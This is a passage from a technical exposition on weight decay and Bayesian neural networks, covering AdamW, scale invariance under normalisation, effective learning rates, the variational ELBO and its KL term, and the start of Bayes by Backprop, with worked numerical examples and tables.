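For small weights this is an L2 penalty of strength $\epsilon\lambda$, as *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) also derives. With the default $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ the penalty is negligible, equivalent to $\sigma_p = 447$ in the setting of the table. The right-hand side grows only when $|w_j|$ comes very close to $1/\lambda$. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved more generally that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a stationary point of the plain loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. The proof requires $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$ and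 a learning rate that does not fall too fast. For $\lambda = 0.01$, the corresponding prior would be uniform between −100 and 100, which is very weak. With small batches, sampling noise keeps $\sqrt{v}$ well above the average gradient, so the table probably describes practice better.

AdamW can still train better models than Adam with an L2 penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that Adam with the L2 penalty did no better than Adam with no penalty, while AdamW cut the test error by a relative 15%. Adam with L2 has the right stationary point for MAP estimation but approaches it poorly, because dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ also weakens the pull towards zero on every weight with large gradients. AdamD, from *Adam-family Methods with Decoupled Weight Decay in Deep Learning* (2023), combines Adam's scaling with the MAP interpretation. It keeps $\lambda w$ out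 of the running averages but still divides it by the gradient scale, so its objective is exactly the loss plus the quadratic penalty. The variational optimiser IVON likewise scales its decay term together with the gradient.

Decoupled decay has a Bayesian interpretation, though not as a prior over the weights. Loshchilov and Hutter report an argument by Laurence Aitchison that treats training as tracking the best value of each weight, which shifts as the other weights change. If one assumes that this value drifts slightly towards zero between steps, Bayes' rule yields a shrinkage that does not depend on the gradient scale. This assumption is about how the optimum moves during training and does not involve $\sigma_p$.

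### Normalisation layers leave no MAP estimate

Batch normalisation takes the input to each unit, subtracts its mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the unit's incoming weights doubles the input, the mean and the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. Layer normalisation does likewise within a single example, provided that the whole weight matrix scales together. Let $u$ be the weights of one such layer and $r$ all the others. Then for every $c > 0$

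$$f(x;\, c\,u,\, r) = f(x;\, u,\, r).$$

This property is scale invariance. Take any setting of the weights and halve $u$. The loss stays the same and the penalty falls, so the original setting was not a minimum. The same argument applies to the halved weights, and so on for ever. The penalised loss approaches its lower limit only as $u$ goes to zero, where the normalisation divides zero by zero. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, state the result formally: with a normalised layer, the penalised loss has no local minima for any Gaussian prior of finite width. No MAP estimate exists. (Software adds a small constant to the denominator, so the invariance fails for extremely small weights.)

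The Bayesian posterior survives, but the prior variance of the layer drops out of it. Let the prior on $u$ be $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_u^2)$ for each weight, independent of $r$, and write $u = \sigma_u z$, where $z$ has a standard Gaussian prior. Scale invariance gives $p(\text{data} \mid u, r) = p(\text{data} \mid z, r)$, and therefore

$$p(z, r \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid z, r)\; p(z)\; p(r).$$

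The right-hand side does not contain $\sigma_u$. Predictions depend only on $z$ and $r$, again by scale invariance, so the predictive distribution does not contain $\sigma_u$ either. The evidence is also independent of $\sigma_u$, so MacKay's method of choosing a prior width by maximising the evidence cannot select a value here. The data give information only about the direction of $u$, so its length keeps its prior distribution. In a large layer, posterior draws of $u$ therefore have lengths far from zero, whereas the penalised loss keeps decreasing as the length shrinks to zero.

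The same holds for a mean-field Gaussian, the approximation that gives each weight its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Variational inference minimises $N\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Multiplying $\sigma_u$ and every $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ in the layer by $c$ leaves each weight's divergence from the prior unchanged, because the divergence depends only on the ratios $\mu_j/\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_j/\sigma_u$. For example, a weight with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 has a divergence of 1.83 from a prior of width 1, and so does a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 from a prior of width 5. The expected loss does not change either, because each draw of $u$ is multiplied by $c$, which does not affect the network's output. Every candidate solution under one prior therefore corresponds to a solution under the other with the same objective value and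 predictions, and the best solutions correspond in the same way.

The proof concerns only the optimum, so a real run of limited length from a fixed starting point can still depend on $\sigma_u$. The output layer is usually not normalised, so its prior variance matters, and so does a single $\sigma_p$ shared by all layers, because it also sets the prior variance of the output layer. Changing the prior variance of some weights in a layer relative to others also has an effect. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found that near-exact posterior sampling performed well over a wide range of prior variances, but that very small ones did harm, which could not happen if every layer were invariant. Its explanation for the wide range is that, beyond a certain prior width, the sampled classifiers are already so confident that widening the prior further changes little, an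 explanation that does not involve normalisation.

Other approximations can break the invariance. The linearised Laplace method replaces the network with a linear function of its weights around the trained setting. According to *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (2022), multiplying the normalised weights by $\gamma < 1$ multiplies this method's predictive variance by $1/\gamma^2$. Halving these weights therefore quadruples the variance, even though the network's output does not change. Antorán and colleagues fix this by giving each normalised layer its own prior precision, chosen using the linear model's evidence, so that the precision adjusts to the scale of the weights.

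ReLU networks have another symmetry, in which multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $c > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Unlike with scale invariance, the L2 penalty has a minimum among these equivalent weights. An incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 have a sum of squares of 17, which falls to its minimum of 8 when both are rescaled to 2. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, proved that this minimum is unique across a whole network. The small classifiers they trained with weight decay never reached it, so even where a MAP estimate exists, ordinary training may stop short of it.

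### What decay does instead

Weight decay still changes the training of normalised networks, often for the better. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, explained why. If the loss ignores the length of $u$, the gradient is perpendicular to $u$, and it doubles when $u$ halves. Only the direction of $u$ affects the network, and an SGD step turns that direction as if the weights had length one and the learning rate were

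$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|u\|^2}.$$

Adam's steps do not depend on the overall size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is $\eta/\|u\|$. Decay raises this rate by shrinking $\|u\|$. Without decay, every step perpendicular to $u$ lengthens it, so learning slows down even if $\eta$ stays constant.

With decay, the two effects come into balance. Let $G$ be the gradient's typical length when $\|u\| = 1$. One step takes away about $2\eta\lambda\|u\|^2$ from the squared length and adds $\eta^2 G^2/\|u\|^2$. Setting these equal gives

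$$\|u\|^2 = G\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{G}.$$

Each step then turns the weights by an angle of about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$. At $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$ that is 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees, regardless of $G$. Van Laarhoven mistakenly prints the effective rate as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. Dividing $\eta$ by his expression for the squared length gives $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, which also agrees with his finding that the best $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\lambda$. Later work, described in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025), confirmed that the long-run behaviour of such networks depends on the product $\eta\lambda$, whereas the width of a prior should not depend on the learning rate.

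Experiments support this. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length one after every update on CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ had almost no effect. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that without decay the effective learning rate of a batch-normalised network fell tenfold in 50 epochs (passes through the data), and that the schedule of this rate explained nearly all of decay's benefit on test data. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) showed that decay shrank normalised layers much faster than the output layer, as expected if shrinking the normalised layers does not raise the loss.

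D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) give the most direct evidence against the MAP reading in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*. They trained image classifiers with the same $\lambda$ but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same small value. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. If weight decay worked by helping training reach a lower penalised loss, these networks should have had similar test errors.

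### Weight decay in language-model training

Language models usually see each piece of text about once, so they have little chance to overfit. If we apply the conversion formula anyway, ten trillion training tokens and $\lambda = 0.1$ give $\sigma_p = 10^{-6}$, far smaller than the weights of any working model.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model and found almost no gap between training and held-out loss even without weight decay. Decay lowered the training loss. They then removed decay and adjusted the learning rate at each step so that $\eta/\|w\|$ matched the run with decay. This reproduced the whole loss curve in 32-bit arithmetic, but the run diverged in the 16-bit format that large training runs normally use, so decay also keeps training numerically stable.

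Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, made 26 comparisons across several architectures, data sets and optimisers. Runs with matched effective learning rates had loss curves that differed by less than 0.005 on average, whereas changing only the random seed in one representative setting moved the loss by 0.011 to 0.016. A run without weight decay, with its learning rate adapted, stayed within 0.0048 of the loss of a run with $\lambda = 0.1$. Nobody has fully explained the match, because transformers, the networks behind language models, are not exactly scale-invariant. Fixing the gains in their normalisation layers brought them closer to scale invariance but worsened the match.

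If weight decay acts through the effective learning rate, that may explain two findings that seem to conflict. *AlphaDecay* (2025) reports that decay consistently improved held-out prediction in models of 60 million to one billion weights. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that one-billion-weight models converged faster without decay in a single pass over 96 billion tokens. Under this explanation, decay should help when the planned learning rate falls too fast and hurt when the schedule is already good. Neither paper matched effective learning rates, so this remains a guess.

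Another way to see the same role is to rewrite the AdamW update as a moving average. With $d = m/(\sqrt v + \epsilon)$ for the scaled gradient,

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{d}{\lambda}\right),$$

so the weights are an average of past updates with a memory of about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. At $\eta = 0.0006$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the memory is 16,700 steps. This reading comes from *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024). *Power Lines* (2025) builds a tuning rule on it. If $B$ is the batch size in tokens, $N$ the number of training tokens and $\tau$ the best memory as a fraction of the run, then

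$$\lambda = \frac{B}{\eta N \tau}.$$

This formula has $N$ in the denominator, as the formula for a prior does, but only because more data mean more steps. It also contains $B$ and $\eta$, which a prior cannot depend on. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that AdamW multiplies $\lambda$ by the learning rate, so decay weakens towards the end of training, and argues against keeping the coefficient constant.

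Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss, but weight decay has other effects. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that models pretrained with larger weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning. Pretraining loss alone would not show this difference.

### Augmentation, exempt weights and early stopping

Even with SGD and no normalisation, it may be unclear which $N$ to use, because image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each picture. Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, counted five crops and two flips per CIFAR-10 image and multiplied $N$ by 10. For $\lambda = 0.0005$, this lowers the matching $\sigma_p$ from 0.2 to 0.063. The choice doesn't affect a MAP estimate, which depends only on the product $N\sigma_p^2$. In variational inference,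 $N$ also sets how narrow the posterior is, and Osawa and colleagues got better results with the larger value.

With data augmentation, no count of an image's copies is really correct. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) argues that the right number of copies is hard to define, and that treating copies as separate data points assumes independent labels, which copies of one picture do not have. Counting all $K$ copies raises each image's likelihood to the power $K$ and, as *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) notes, makes the posterior too narrow. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) puts the effective sample size of an image's copies between one and the number of copies. Some researchers suspect that this ambiguity causes the cold posterior effect, the finding that artificially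 sharpened posteriors predict better.

Practitioners also often exempt biases and normalisation parameters from decay. A coefficient of zero corresponds to an infinitely wide prior, which works for MAP estimation but makes the KL divergence infinite. A variational network therefore has to give these parameters a prior of finite width or learn a single value for each, as Osawa and colleagues did with their batch-normalisation parameters.

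Early stopping regularises without any prior. Take the one-weight regression with three data points, drop the penalty, and follow gradient descent in very small steps from $w = 0$. With $t$ for the learning rate times the number of steps, the weight is

$$w(t) = 2.014\left(1 - e^{-1.167\,t}\right).$$

It passes 1.88, the MAP estimate under $\sigma_p = 1$, at $t = 2.3$. Stopping there has the same effect as the prior, even if no prior was chosen. For linear regression in general, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) proves that stopping at time $t$ gives at most 1.69 times the estimation error of an L2 penalty with $\lambda = 1/t$. For discrete steps, *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that the stopped solution is exactly that of a generalised L2 penalty, with a different strength in each direction. A network trained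 with both weight decay and early stopping is more strongly regularised than its $\lambda$ implies.

### When a match is still worth making

Weight decay can be converted to a Gaussian prior when a network has no normalisation and is trained close to convergence on a fixed data set, using SGD or a version of Adam that keeps the stationary points of the penalised loss. Small regression networks often meet these conditions. A comparison between weight decay and variational inference can then use the same prior for both and test only the effect of using a distribution over weights.

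In a normalised network, converting weight decay to a prior width is meaningful only for the layers that are not scale-invariant, usually the output layer. For the other layers, the optimal predictions are the same for any $\sigma_u$, so it is sensible to choose one that suits the initial weights and the learning rate. When the baseline uses AdamW, copying its $\lambda$ into a prior is a mistake. It is better to tune the prior width separately, with as much search as the baseline's weight decay received.

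## The variational objective and the L2 penalty inside it

The training objective of a variational network already contains an L2 penalty, as part of the KL divergence between the approximate posterior and the Gaussian prior. The penalty's strength is determined by $\sigma_p$ and $N$. A variational network therefore needs no separate weight decay, and adding it changes the prior.

### The evidence lower bound

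Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the $q(w)$ with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. The obstacle, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out, is that the true distribution is unknown. Bayes' rule gets round most of it. Write $\mathbb{E}_q$ for an average over weights drawn from $q$. Replacing the posterior with likelihood times prior, divided by the evidence, gives

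$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w \mid \text{data})) &= \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid \text{data})\bigr] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log q(w) - \log p(\text{data} \mid w) - \log p(w)\bigr] + \log p(\text{data}) \\
&= N\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \log p(\text{data}).
\end{aligned}$$

The last term, the log evidence, depends on the data, the network and the prior but not on $q$, so it is the same for every candidate. We can therefore minimise the divergence from the posterior by minimising the sum of the other two terms, without computing the evidence.

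The negative of those two terms is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = -N\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \log p(\text{data}) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w \mid \text{data})).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015), which introduced Bayes by Backprop, calls the two parts of the objective the likelihood cost and the complexity cost.

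For the regression with one weight and three training points, the log evidence has a closed form and equals −4.20. The table compares four Gaussian candidates for $q$.

| Mean of $q$ | Standard deviation of $q$ | $N\,\mathbb{E}_q[L]$ | KL from the prior | ELBO | KL from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.88 | 0.26 (exact posterior) | 1.55 | 2.65 | −4.20 | 0 |
| 1.88 | 0.60 | 3.60 | 1.96 | −5.56 | 1.36 |
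| 1.88 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 4.26 | −5.36 | 1.16 |
| 0 | 1 (the prior) | 36.4 | 0 | −36.4 | 32.2 |

The last two columns differ by 4.20 in every row, so ranking candidates by the ELBO gives the same order as ranking them by the final column, which can't be computed for a real network. The narrow candidate fits the data better than the exact posterior does, but its ELBO is worse because its KL divergence from the prior is much larger.

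### The Gaussian KL term by term

With a mean-field Gaussian $q$ and an independent Gaussian prior, the KL divergence is a sum over weights. For one weight, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

$$\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} = \log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma} - \frac{(w-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{w^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

Under $q$, the average of $(w-\mu)^2$ is $\sigma^2$ and the average of $w^2$ is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Substituting these and sorting the terms gives

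$$\mathrm{KL} = \underbrace{\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma_p^2}}_{\text{L2 penalty on the mean}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2} + \log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma}}_{\text{cost of the spread}}.$$

In the KL term, the mean appears only in the L2 penalty, which is the same penalty that MAP estimation puts on the weight itself. The term for the spread is zero at $\sigma = \sigma_p$ and positive everywhere else, so it pulls $\sigma$ towards the prior's width.

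Take a weight with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ under a prior with $\sigma_p = 0.2$. Its KL divergence is

$$0.125 + 0.031 - 0.5 + 1.386 = 1.04 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The L2 part is 0.125, only 12% of the total. The table keeps the mean at 0.1 and varies the spread.

| $\sigma$ | L2 part | Cost of the spread | Total (nats) |
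|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.125 | 4.80 | 4.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Hinton and van Camp explained the penalty on precision by counting the bits needed to communicate a weight. A sender uses random bits to draw a weight from $q$, rounded to a fine tolerance $t$, and transmits it in a code based on the prior. This takes $-\log t - \log p(w)$ nats. The receiver, who also gets the network's errors, can reconstruct the training labels, rerun the learning algorithm and arrive at the same $q$. From $q$ and the weight, the receiver can recover the random bits, which amount to $-\log t - \log q(w)$ nats. The tolerance cancels when these are subtracted from the message length, and the average net length is the KL divergence. With $t = 0.0001$, our weight takes 12.5 bits to send and the receiver recovers 11.0, so the net length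 is 1.5 bits, or 1.04 nats.

By the same argument, ordinary weight decay is inefficient, because it corresponds to a code that sends every weight to the same fine tolerance, whether or not the predictions depend on it. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits".

The data stop the spread from growing all the way to $\sigma_p$. If $h$ is the curvature (second derivative) of the average loss along one weight and the spread is small, noise in that weight raises the expected loss by about $\frac{1}{2}h\sigma^2$. Setting the derivative of $\frac{N}{2}h\sigma^2 + \mathrm{KL}$ with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives

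$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = N h + \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}.$$

This is the sum of precisions from the one-weight regression, where $Nh = 14$ and the prior added 1. Our weight with $\sigma = 0.05$ has a precision of 400, of which the prior supplies 25 and the data must supply 375. A weight that does not affect the loss has $h = 0$ and keeps the prior's spread.

### Why the KL is divided by N

Most training code averages the loss over a batch, so it makes sense to divide the whole objective by $N$:

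$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(N\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Bigr) = \mathbb{E}_q[L(w)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{N}.$$

The average loss on a random batch, computed with weights drawn from $q$, estimates the first term, and the second term is added to this estimate at every step. The example in the documentation of Microsoft's Bayesianize library, which converts PyTorch networks into Bayesian ones, does this by adding `kl / dataset_size` to the averaged cross-entropy.

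The KL gradient on the mean is $\mu/\sigma_p^2$, which for our weight is $0.1/0.04 = 2.5$. Divided by $N = 50{,}000$, it is 0.00005. Weight decay with $\lambda = 0.0005$ contributes the same amount, $\lambda\mu = 0.0005 \times 0.1 = 0.00005$, as the conversion between $\lambda$ and $\sigma_p$ requires. Under plain gradient descent, the variational network's mean therefore gets the same shrinkage as an ordinary network's weight. Adam divides this gradient by $\sqrt{v}$ along with the rest, so the L2 part behaves as it does in Adam with an L2 penalty, not as in AdamW.

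Another convention sums the loss over each batch and divides the KL by the number of batches $M$. Graves justified it by describing a sender who transmits the weights once for the whole data set but the errors separately for every batch. Both conventions are correct, but mixing them is an easy mistake that produces no error message. With batches of 128, an averaged loss plus $\mathrm{KL}/M$ makes the KL term 128 times too large, and the L2 part then acts like $\lambda = 0.064$ instead of 0.0005. A summed loss plus $\mathrm{KL}/N$ makes the KL term 128 times too small.

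The KL shares can differ between batches, as long as they add up to one over each pass through the data. Blundell and colleagues gave batch $i$ the share $2^{M-i}/(2^M - 1)$ and found that this worked well. This puts about half of the KL on the first batch and 99.9% on the first ten, so for most of the pass the network trains almost entirely on the data. The batch losses add up to the original objective if the means and spreads stay fixed, but training updates both after each batch, so the equivalence is only approximate.

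### Adding weight decay counts the prior twice

Suppose someone converts a tuned classifier into a variational network with $\sigma_p = 0.2$ and leaves the optimiser's weight decay at 0.0005. The KL term already shrinks each mean at that rate, so the total becomes 0.001. The means behave as if the prior had a standard deviation of 0.14, while the KL term still pulls the weights' standard deviations towards 0.2. The network may predict as well as before, or even better, but the results are no longer for the prior stated in the write-up.

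The effect on the spreads can be much worse. Blundell and colleagues store the standard deviation as $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, which keeps it positive for any $\rho$, and train $\rho$ by gradient descent. An optimiser set to decay all its parameters also pulls $\rho$ towards 0, where $\sigma = 0.69$. For our weight, $\rho = -2.97$, so the decay gradient is $0.0005 \times (-2.97) = -0.0015$, about 80 times the KL gradient on $\rho$ and in the same direction. If the curvature of the loss stayed the same, the spread would settle near 0.29 instead of 0.05, wider than the prior itself. Switching off the optimiser's weight decay for every weight that has a KL term fixes this. Parameters that keep a single learned value, such as those of normalisation layers, have no KL term, so decaying them does not count anything twice.

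### A vanishing spread gives MAP, a fixed one gives noise and L2

Weight decay is the right addition when the spread is not learned. Hold every $\sigma$ at the same constant. The cost of the spread is then a constant too, and the objective reduces to

$$N\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\bigl[L(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)\bigr] + \frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\|\mu\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

with $\epsilon$ a vector of independent standard Gaussian draws. Training on this objective means adding Gaussian noise to the weights before each gradient calculation and applying ordinary L2 regularisation to the means.

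As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the noise disappears and the objective becomes, apart from a constant, the MAP objective $N L(\mu) + \|\mu\|^2/2\sigma_p^2$. MAP estimation is thus variational inference with a spike for $q$. The spike is a bad approximation by the variational objective, however, because the constant contains $\log(\sigma_p/\sigma)$ for every weight and grows without limit. At $\sigma = 0.001$ it is already 4.8 nats per weight. Graves concluded that a network with a spike posterior usually cannot compress its training labels, because sending the weights takes more bits than they save. On his speech data, the network with learned spreads reduced the total code length, for errors plus weights, to 28.6% of the length of a code that treats all phonemes as equally likely. With a fixed spread, the figure was 54.2%.

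His 2011 experiments also allow a rough division of the benefit, since they add the ingredients one at a time.

| Training method | Phoneme error |
|---|---|
| No noise, no prior | 27.1% |
| L2 penalty, no noise | 27.4% |
| Noise with fixed $\sigma = 0.075$, no prior | 25.4% |
| The same noise with a Gaussian prior | 24.7% |
| Learned $\sigma$ with a Gaussian prior | 23.8% |

Noise alone gives about half of the improvement from 27.1% to 23.8%, and the L2 penalty alone gives none of it. The improvements from 25.4% to 24.7% and 23.8% are less certain because the last two networks trained on slightly more recordings. Graves also fitted the width of the prior to the weights for those two networks. The test set had only 192 utterances.

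Kunze, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian Mean Field Regularizes by Limiting Learned Information*, offered an explanation for why the noise helps. They treat the means as the parameters of a different model, in which Gaussian noise corrupts each parameter before it reaches the network. A point estimate in that noisy model has the same objective as variational inference with a fixed spread in the original one. Since the data depend on the parameters only through their corrupted copies, the parameters cannot share more information with the data than with those copies. For $D$ weights this cap is

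$$\frac{D}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

the classical capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise. At $\sigma_p = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ it is 2.0 bits per weight. If the network learns its spreads, a similar argument gives 0.45 bits per weight, and reducing the KL weight to 0.01 raises that only to 0.68.

In an experiment on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a network of six convolutional layers, increasing the noise lowered the likelihood on the training images and raised it on the test images until the two met. Beyond that point the noise overwhelmed the signal and both likelihoods fell. In a small image-reconstruction network trained on 200 handwritten digits, the test score declined for every prior width tested as the noise became very small, which suggests that a fixed L2 penalty without noise was too weak a regulariser there.

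These results show that noise regularises, but they are weaker evidence for the information cap. The labels of 5,000 images in ten classes hold at most 16,600 bits. The convolutional layers have about 740,000 weights, so even a cap of 0.1 bits per weight would allow more than four times the information needed to memorise every label. Kunze and colleagues also found that the noise per weight mattered more than the network's total capacity, and that the prior's width had an effect that the capacity did not predict. They acknowledge that the theorems linking limited information to good generalisation assume exact inference in the noisy model, whereas training finds a point estimate.

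### Which penalties can be KL terms

The L2 penalty on the means comes from choosing a single Gaussian as the prior. Blundell and colleagues got their best results with a prior that mixes a wide and a narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero. The KL has no simple formula for that prior, but their method can estimate it from the sampled weights. When a formula did exist, estimating the KL this way made the results neither better nor worse.

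The derivation can also run backwards, from a penalty on $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to the prior behind it. Split the KL divergence into

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -H(q) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(w)],$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$ and depends only on $\sigma$. The other term averages the log-prior over Gaussian noise around $\mu$. Seen as a function of $\mu$, it is a blurred copy of the log-prior, so a given penalty fixes what the blurred copy must be, and removing the blur recovers the log-prior. A general theorem does this with Fourier transforms, which turn blurring into multiplication and so turn its removal into division. Under some technical conditions, a penalty is a KL term exactly when the recovered function is the same for every $\sigma$ and its exponential has a finite integral, so that it can serve as a probability density.

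Suppose a penalty has the form $a(\sigma^2) + b(\sigma^2)\,\mu^2$, where $a$ and $b$ can be any functions. It can equal the KL divergence from $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$ to a fixed prior, up to a constant, only if that prior is a zero-mean Gaussian. The log density of such a prior is $-c\,w^2$ plus a constant, where $c = 1/(2\sigma_p^2)$, and averaging $-c\,w^2$ over $w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$ gives $-c\,\mu^2 - c\,\sigma^2$. So $b$ must be the constant $c$, and $a$ must equal $\sigma^2/(2\sigma_p^2) - \log\sigma$ plus a constant. Apart from the additive constant, only $\sigma_p$ can still be chosen freely.

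This corollary excludes several penalties that look reasonable:

- An L2 penalty on the means with learned spreads and no spread term matches no prior. Without the $-\log\sigma$ term nothing rewards a wide posterior, and training will usually drive the spreads to zero and end at the MAP estimate.
- The KL term with extra weight decay on the means matches no prior either, because the pull on the mean implies one width and the pull on the spread another.
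- The KL term multiplied by a factor $\beta$ fails as well, since it changes the coefficient of $\log\sigma$, which is why a KL weight is better understood as a change to the likelihood.

An L1 penalty $|\mu|$ also matches no prior when $q$ is Gaussian, but for a different reason. The penalty has a corner at zero, while averaging the negative log prior over a Gaussian of any positive width gives a smooth function of $\mu$. A Laplace prior therefore gives a rounded version of $|\mu|$. It gives the exact L1 penalty only if $q$ is a point mass, because then there is no averaging.

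### Choosing the width from the initial weights

The corollary leaves $\sigma_p$ open. The researchers who proved the theorem suggested that a sensible prior should also be usable for drawing a network's initial weights. A standard initialisation scheme, due to Glorot and Bengio, keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. In the simplified form they used, it gives each weight a variance of $1/P$, where $P$ is the number of weights entering its unit. Setting $\sigma_p = 1/\sqrt{P}$ and converting to weight decay gives

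$$\lambda = \frac{P}{N},$$

a separate coefficient for each layer, with nothing left to tune. For 50,000 examples the common value $\lambda = 0.0005$ corresponds to $P = 25$. A layer of $3 \times 3$ filters over 512 channels has $P = 4{,}608$, and its predicted coefficient is 0.09, about 180 times larger.

They tested the recipe in 2020 on CIFAR-10, with 42,000 training images, using a network with two convolutional layers and a version of VGG19, a much deeper design. Both networks had point-valued weights, so the experiment concerned MAP training and not a learned posterior. To prune the networks, they removed each unit whose weight vector had shrunk almost to zero after every epoch, then continued training without the penalty in a final phase.

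Besides L2 and L1, the experiments also tested the group lasso, which penalises the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, and a reversed version for outgoing weights. The table gives the best accuracy of the usual method, which scales the layers by convention and searches for one overall factor. The next column uses the predicted scaling between layers, also with the best overall factor, and the column after that uses the full prediction with no search.

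| Penalty | Network | Usual scaling, best factor | Predicted scaling, best factor | Full prediction | Best factor ÷ predicted factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Small | 88.00% | 88.69% | 88.25% | 0.3 |
| L2 | VGG19 | 93.35% | 93.48% | 93.28% | 0.1 |
| L1 | Small | 88.36% | 88.41% | 87.48% | 0.1 |
| L1 | VGG19 | 93.17% | 92.89% | 92.74% | 0.1 |
| Group lasso | Small | 88.43% | 88.67% | 87.45% | 0.01 |
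| Group lasso | VGG19 | 92.78% | 92.35% | 92.24% | 0.01 |
| Reversed group lasso | Small | 88.04% | 88.32% | 85.49% | 0.03 |
| Reversed group lasso | VGG19 | 93.37% | 93.03% | 92.85% | 0.1 |

For the L2 penalty, the full prediction did about as well as a search. The differences are smaller than the variation between the three runs behind each figure, and the search has a slight advantage because its figures are the best of several test accuracies. The predicted scaling between layers did slightly better than the usual scaling on the small network and, except for L2, slightly worse on VGG19.

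The predicted overall strength was too high in all eight rows. The best factor was a tenth of the predicted one in four rows, and across all rows it ranged from a hundredth to about a third. For L2, a tenth of the penalty means a prior about three times wider than the distribution of the initial weights. The researchers suggested that the Bayesian factor $1/N$ may itself make the penalty too strong. They also suspected the width rule, which ignores a layer's position in the network even though pruning removed far more units from later layers than from early ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because a smaller overall factor and a wider prior have the same effect on a point estimate. They would differ in a variational network. Widening the prior there also raises the standard deviation that the KL term pulls each weight's posterior toward, while a smaller factor on the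 KL leaves it unchanged.

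## Training the approximate posterior by gradient descent

The KL term of the variational objective has a closed form when the prior and the approximate posterior $q$ are both Gaussian. The expected loss $\mathbb{E}_q[L(w)]$ does not, because it is an average over all weight settings under $q$. The Bayes by Backprop algorithm of Blundell and colleagues estimates the gradient of the expected loss from one random weight setting per step, using the same backward pass that trains an ordinary network.

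### One training step

The algorithm stores two numbers for each weight, a mean $\mu$ and an unconstrained number $\rho$ that gives the spread $\sigma = \log(1 + e^\rho)$. It draws $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and sets

$$w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon.$$

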